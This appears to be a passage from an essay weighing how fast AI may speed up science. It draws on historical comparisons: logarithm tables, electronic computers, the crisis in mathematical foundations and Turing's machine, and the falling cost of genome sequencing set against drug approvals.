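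Over the longer run the effect is hard to find. Jones points out that a phone today holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people could have carried in the early 1970s, yet American income per person kept growing at its usual 2% a year. Spending on information technology has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% of the economy since the 1980s, because prices fell about as fast as purchases grew. This is what his weak-links model predicts. He estimates that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer.

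Jones adds that the great inventions may have kept growth from falling, in which case the flat line hides a large benefit. National income also largely leaves out benefits such as a free weather forecast that saves a fishing boat. So the economic record doesn't show that computers did little for science. It is better evidence on timing, and Jones writes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

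### Tables and computers under the four questions

| | Logarithm tables | Electronic computers |
|---|---|---|
| What became cheap | multiplying and dividing by hand | arithmetic of every kind |
| What stayed scarce | observations as good as Tycho's | observations, explanations, and equations for most subjects |
| How long the sciences took to feel it | 13 years, to Kepler's planetary tables | 20 years or more, to forecasts useful beyond a day |
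| What else changed | elliptical orbits, the telescope | satellites, cloud physics, new ways to combine data |

By this test the comparison is more useful than those with proof and notation, because arithmetic did limit progress in some sciences and people measured the effect of removing that limit. Astronomy gained quickly from logarithms because Kepler already had the data and the laws. Weather forecasting gained slowly from computers, as each improvement exposed the next shortage. On this evidence, AI should help first where the measurements exist and reasoning limits progress.

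AI may avoid some of the delays that computers faced. Scientists at Cambridge had to queue for a single computer, EDSAC II, whereas many scientists already use AI every day. AI can also write the programs that Swinnerton-Dyer had to punch into cards. This may save years of waiting for machines and skills, though it would not have sped up the launch of the weather satellites.

A more basic objection to the comparison is that AI does more than calculate. Computers did the sums that people gave them, as Buzzard says of both the prime tables and EDSAC II, and people supplied the ideas. If AI also decides what to try, the history of computers is a poor guide to its effects.

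AI differs from earlier computer programs, but the line between them is blurry. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by choosing its own steps from given axioms. Today's models choose far better and in far more subjects. In October 2025 five mathematicians who study ways of shuffling a deck of cards wanted pairs of shuffles with a large value of a certain quantity. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, worked on the problem overnight. When the mathematicians studied its code, they found that for decks whose size is a power of two it relied on enormous higher-dimensional cubes among the shuffles. Nobody had asked about cubes, and the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. AlphaEvolve didn't flag it, though. The mathematicians had picked the question, and they recognised what was interesting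 in the answer.

Choosing the question seems to be harder for machines than choosing the method. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, say there is still little evidence that AI can pose interesting mathematical questions of its own. They tested this with a system that analyzed data on surfaces made of triangles, proposed patterns, and then attempted to prove them. One famous pattern is that corners minus edges plus faces always comes to 2 for a solid without holes, such as a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a shape with one hole, like a picture frame, the answer is 0. Explaining the difference requires an exact notion of a hole, which took mathematicians more than a century to develop. The system arrived at this notion, and it identified the numbers that count holes more often when it had to consider whether its conjectures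 were provable. Commercial language models did poorly on a similar task, even though they had been trained on text about the subject. This was one small test of an idea that people already had, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can find new ones.

Litt seems to hold both views. In September 2026, half a year after he called AI bigger than the computer, he and Li discussed what models still lack, including the ability to build theories and identify the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*).

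Better choices would help the sciences more than faster calculation did, because a good choice can make an experiment unnecessary. But they would not have shortened Kepler's wait for observations of Mars. Tycho's best choice was to spend twenty years measuring the planets more precisely than anyone then needed, and if an AI recommended such a programme today, someone would still have to pay for it and carry it out.

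## The comparison with the crisis in foundations and the genome project

In his essay on mathematics and AI, Tao likens the situation in 2026, with the arrival of AI, to the crisis in foundations of about 1900 to 1930, when mathematicians doubted the basic rules of their subject.

### What Tao takes from the crisis

Nineteenth-century mathematicians reasoned about sets (collections of things) without saying exactly which sets exist. Most assumed that any property defines one. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that this assumption leads to a contradiction. Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of all cats, for instance, is not a cat. Under the assumption, there is also a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then by definition it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

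In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms that avoid the paradox by letting mathematicians form new sets only in a few approved ways, such as picking members out of a set they already have. David Hilbert hoped to prove that such a system could never produce a contradiction. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931. He numbered formulas and proofs, which turned claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers, and constructed a statement that is true exactly when the system has no proof of it. A system that proves only true statements can't prove this one, so it is true but unprovable. Gödel also showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

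Mathematicians came out of this with an explicit set of rules that people could inspect, teach and later mechanise. Tao expects them to have to be similarly explicit now about values and practices instead of truth, by saying openly what they count as a contribution and what they reward. His five stages from proof to textbook are a first attempt at this. He does not use the comparison to forecast the speed of research.

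Venkatesh gives a reason to think the two crises are connected. He writes that mathematics responded to the earlier one "by trying to mechanize itself", which obscured the human side of the subject. The American mathematician Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms, noticed at the time that the axioms allow only one answer to a question but don't require anyone to ask it. If Venkatesh is right, AI is now forcing mathematicians to discuss this human side, which they set aside a century ago.

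Tao predicts that the community will emerge stronger. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, rejects this and calls for mathematicians to stop using AI altogether. He points out that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample itself reported AI-generated thoughts. He compares mathematicians who pass proofs along this way to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, but the win means nothing. By late September about 700 people had joined an association that grew out of his essay.

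The good outcome of the crisis in foundations by 1930 is weak evidence that AI's effect on mathematics will turn out well, especially since companies have a commercial interest in AI and nobody had one in the paradoxes of 1901. It is also no evidence that other sciences will progress faster. Between 1901 and 1930, Einstein completed general relativity and Heisenberg founded matrix mechanics, and neither had to wait for logicians to agree on what a set is.

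### From Hilbert's question to a computer

One consequence of the crisis does seem relevant to the speed of progress. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide, for any statement in a standard logical language, whether it follows from the rules of logic. De Mol (2018), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, links this decision problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

To show that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define "procedure". He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He also described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do.

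The rest of the argument resembles Russell's paradox. In the version textbooks now use, suppose some machine could always tell whether a table of rules will eventually stop. Someone could then use it to build a machine D that checks whether a table's rules would stop when applied to the table itself. D runs forever if they would and stops if they wouldn't. Applied to its own table, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, so the supposed machine can't exist. The claim that a given machine stops can be written as a statement in Hilbert's language, so no procedure can decide all such statements.

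A modern computer closely resembles the universal machine, because it keeps its programs in memory and can run any of them. The Manchester "Baby" was the first to run a program stored this way, on June 21, 1948. That was 12 years after Turing's paper, which would make this one of the fastest developments from pure logic to a working machine.

Historians disagree about how much the paper had to do with it. ETHW's *Milestones:Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, from a wiki on engineering history, says the modern definition of a computer follows Turing's principles. It also describes a personal link through Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, led the group at Bletchley Park that used the Colossus codebreaking machines, and then promoted computing at Manchester. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* credits Turing's report of late 1945 as the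 first relatively complete design for an electronic stored-program computer.

By contrast, Haigh (2013), in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer*, cites historians who found that few people in the 1940s understood what Turing's theory had to do with real computers. *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) warns that writers often merge Turing's universal machine, the stored-program computer and the design for the American computer EDVAC into one idea, which hides how different the early computers were.

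Engineers also had practical reasons to build computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, finished in 1945, to calculate firing tables for artillery. ENIAC could work out a shell's path in about 30 seconds, but setting up a new problem by moving cables and switches could take days. Storing the instructions in electronic memory removed that delay, and engineers could see the benefit without knowing about the decision problem. The engineers Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built the Baby largely to test a new kind of memory tube. Konrad Zuse had a programmable machine running in Berlin in 1941 without knowing Turing's work.

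Turing's 1936 paper made clear that one machine could do every kind of calculation. But stored-program computers would probably have arrived within a few years of 1948 even without the work in logic, since wartime electronics had made them possible and several groups wanted them. The 12 years between the paper and the first such computer therefore can't be used to estimate how long a theorem takes to become a technology.

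Judged by the four questions, the crisis eventually made proofs easy to check, but finding them remained hard. In 1908 Russell published a solution to his paradox that sorted objects into types and forbade statements that mix them wrongly. Lean, the proof checker that AI now depends on, uses a distant descendant of that system. The work on foundations took about a century, and the invention of the computer, to produce such a checker.

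### The end of the "heroic age"

McBurnett quotes an October 2026 interview with Tao titled "No More Heroes". Tao said there was "something romantic" about the heroic age, when Andrew Wiles could work on Fermat's Last Theorem in an attic for seven years. He said mathematics was moving to an industrial era on a much larger scale. McBurnett adds that physics and biology made this change generations ago, citing ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment with thousands of authors, and the Human Genome Project.

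In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford that spring, Tao explains why mathematicians' papers have had only one or two authors for decades. A proof fails if one key step is wrong, so each collaborator must trust or check all the others, whereas one slightly inaccurate measurement usually doesn't ruin a biologist's work. Lean removes much of the need for trust, so strangers can now divide a proof between them. Mathematicians had tried this without Lean in the Polymath projects, open collaborations run on blogs. Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and one Polymath project cut that figure to 246 in about a year. But volunteers had to check every contribution by hand, so the projects couldn't grow.

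The ATLAS collaboration in particle physics is a poor guide to what happens next in mathematics. Particle physicists formed huge teams because each new measurement had become so expensive. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but finding it took until 2012 and required a 27-kilometre accelerator and thousands of people. Mathematics, by contrast, is growing in scale because proofs have become easier to produce.

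The genome project is the closer comparison. Tao likens today's abundance of proofs to the abundance of data that gene sequencing brought to genetics. He expects new kinds of work to follow, and told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians will be able to solve thousands of problems at once and study them statistically, much as geneticists now study thousands of genomes.

Geneticists could combine their results more easily than mathematicians can combine the work of AI agents. In 1996 the leaders of the genome project agreed that laboratories should release new stretches of sequence within about a day, and everyone's pieces fitted into a single shared map. Tao complains that AI agents often prove the same small statement over and over in slightly different forms, where a person would write one general lemma that others could reuse. This makes their work hard to fit into the shared Lean library.

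### The price of a genome

The genome project took 13 years and about $3 billion, and ended in 2003. Since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres would spend to read one human genome. That figure fell about 180,000-fold, from $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022. Computing costs that halved every two years would have fallen only about 1,300-fold in that time. Most of the proportional drop came after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost fell 20-fold in the following year.

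If making one step much cheaper could speed up a whole science, cheaper genome sequencing should have sped up medicine. When President Bill Clinton announced the draft sequence of the human genome in June 2000, he predicted that it would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. The table compares the cost of sequencing a genome with the average number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year.

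| Period | Cost of one genome, late in the period | New drugs approved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | not tracked | 37 |
| 2001–2005 | $16 million | 24 |
| 2006–2010 | $29,000 | 22 |
| 2011–2015 | $1,200 | 36 |
| 2016–2020 | $700 | 46 |
| 2021–2024 | $525 (2022) | 48 |

Drug approvals have doubled since their low point, but they are only about 30% above their level in the late 1990s, before the human genome was sequenced.

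Companies also spent far more on each new drug. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline continued through the first decade of cheaper sequencing and stopped around 2010. In 2019 the industry spent $83 billion on research, by the Congressional Budget Office's count, and the FDA approved 48 drugs, about $1.7 billion each.

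The end of the decline may reflect benefits of the genome project arriving ten years late, but nobody can say how much of the recovery sequencing caused. Regulators also created faster reviews over the same years, and companies moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where trials can be small. A 2024 study led by Eric Minikel found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. The gene PCSK9 is an example of such a link. In 2003 researchers traced very high cholesterol in some French families to the gene, and others soon found that people born with a broken copy had low cholesterol and little heart disease. Regulators approved drugs that block the protein it encodes in 2015. But if one programme in ten had genetic support and the others succeeded as often as before, total successes would rise by only 16%.

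Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in 2016 that also applies to AI. A laboratory test is useful if its results correlate with what happens in patients. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many drug candidates. Cheap sequencing, like faster screening, mostly gave drug companies more candidates, while their tests in cells and mice predicted the effect on patients about as badly as before. An AI that proposes more candidates would run into the same limit, but one that helped build a better test could help a great deal.

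### Where cheap sequencing helped

Sequencing helped most with problems that reading DNA could nearly solve by itself. Many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, so finding the fault gives a diagnosis. In a British pilot study published in 2021, researchers sequenced members of about 2,200 families who had typically spent some six years looking for a diagnosis, and found one for a quarter of the patients. For about a quarter of those diagnosed, the result immediately affected their care or a relative's, while the rest learned the cause but had no new treatment.

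Virus research is a similar case. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus around January 10, 2020, and within three days researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses. Manufacturing and trials took up nearly all the time before regulators authorised it. Later in the pandemic, laboratories could spot a new variant within weeks by comparing millions of virus genomes.

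Cancer treatment also benefited, but more slowly. In 2002 a team at the Sanger Institute found mutations in the gene BRAF in about two-thirds of the melanomas they tested. Vemurafenib, a drug that targets the altered protein, reached American patients nine years later. In its main trial, it held the disease back for 5.3 months in a typical patient before the tumours became resistant, compared with 1.6 months on chemotherapy.

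Ji Jingjie (季敬杰) reports that Zhao Yajie, a scientist at Changping Laboratory, told the Pujiang forum that 25 years after the genome project people still understand very little of what the sequence means. About 98% of its 3 billion letters don't code for proteins. Most common diseases involve many genes with small effects. Zhao said most studies of these diseases find only simple statistical links between a spot in the genome and an illness, which can't explain how the genes are regulated or how the illness develops. Geneticists have had this backlog for two decades, and the data are public. AI is a natural fit for this work if existing measurements are enough to infer what the letters do.
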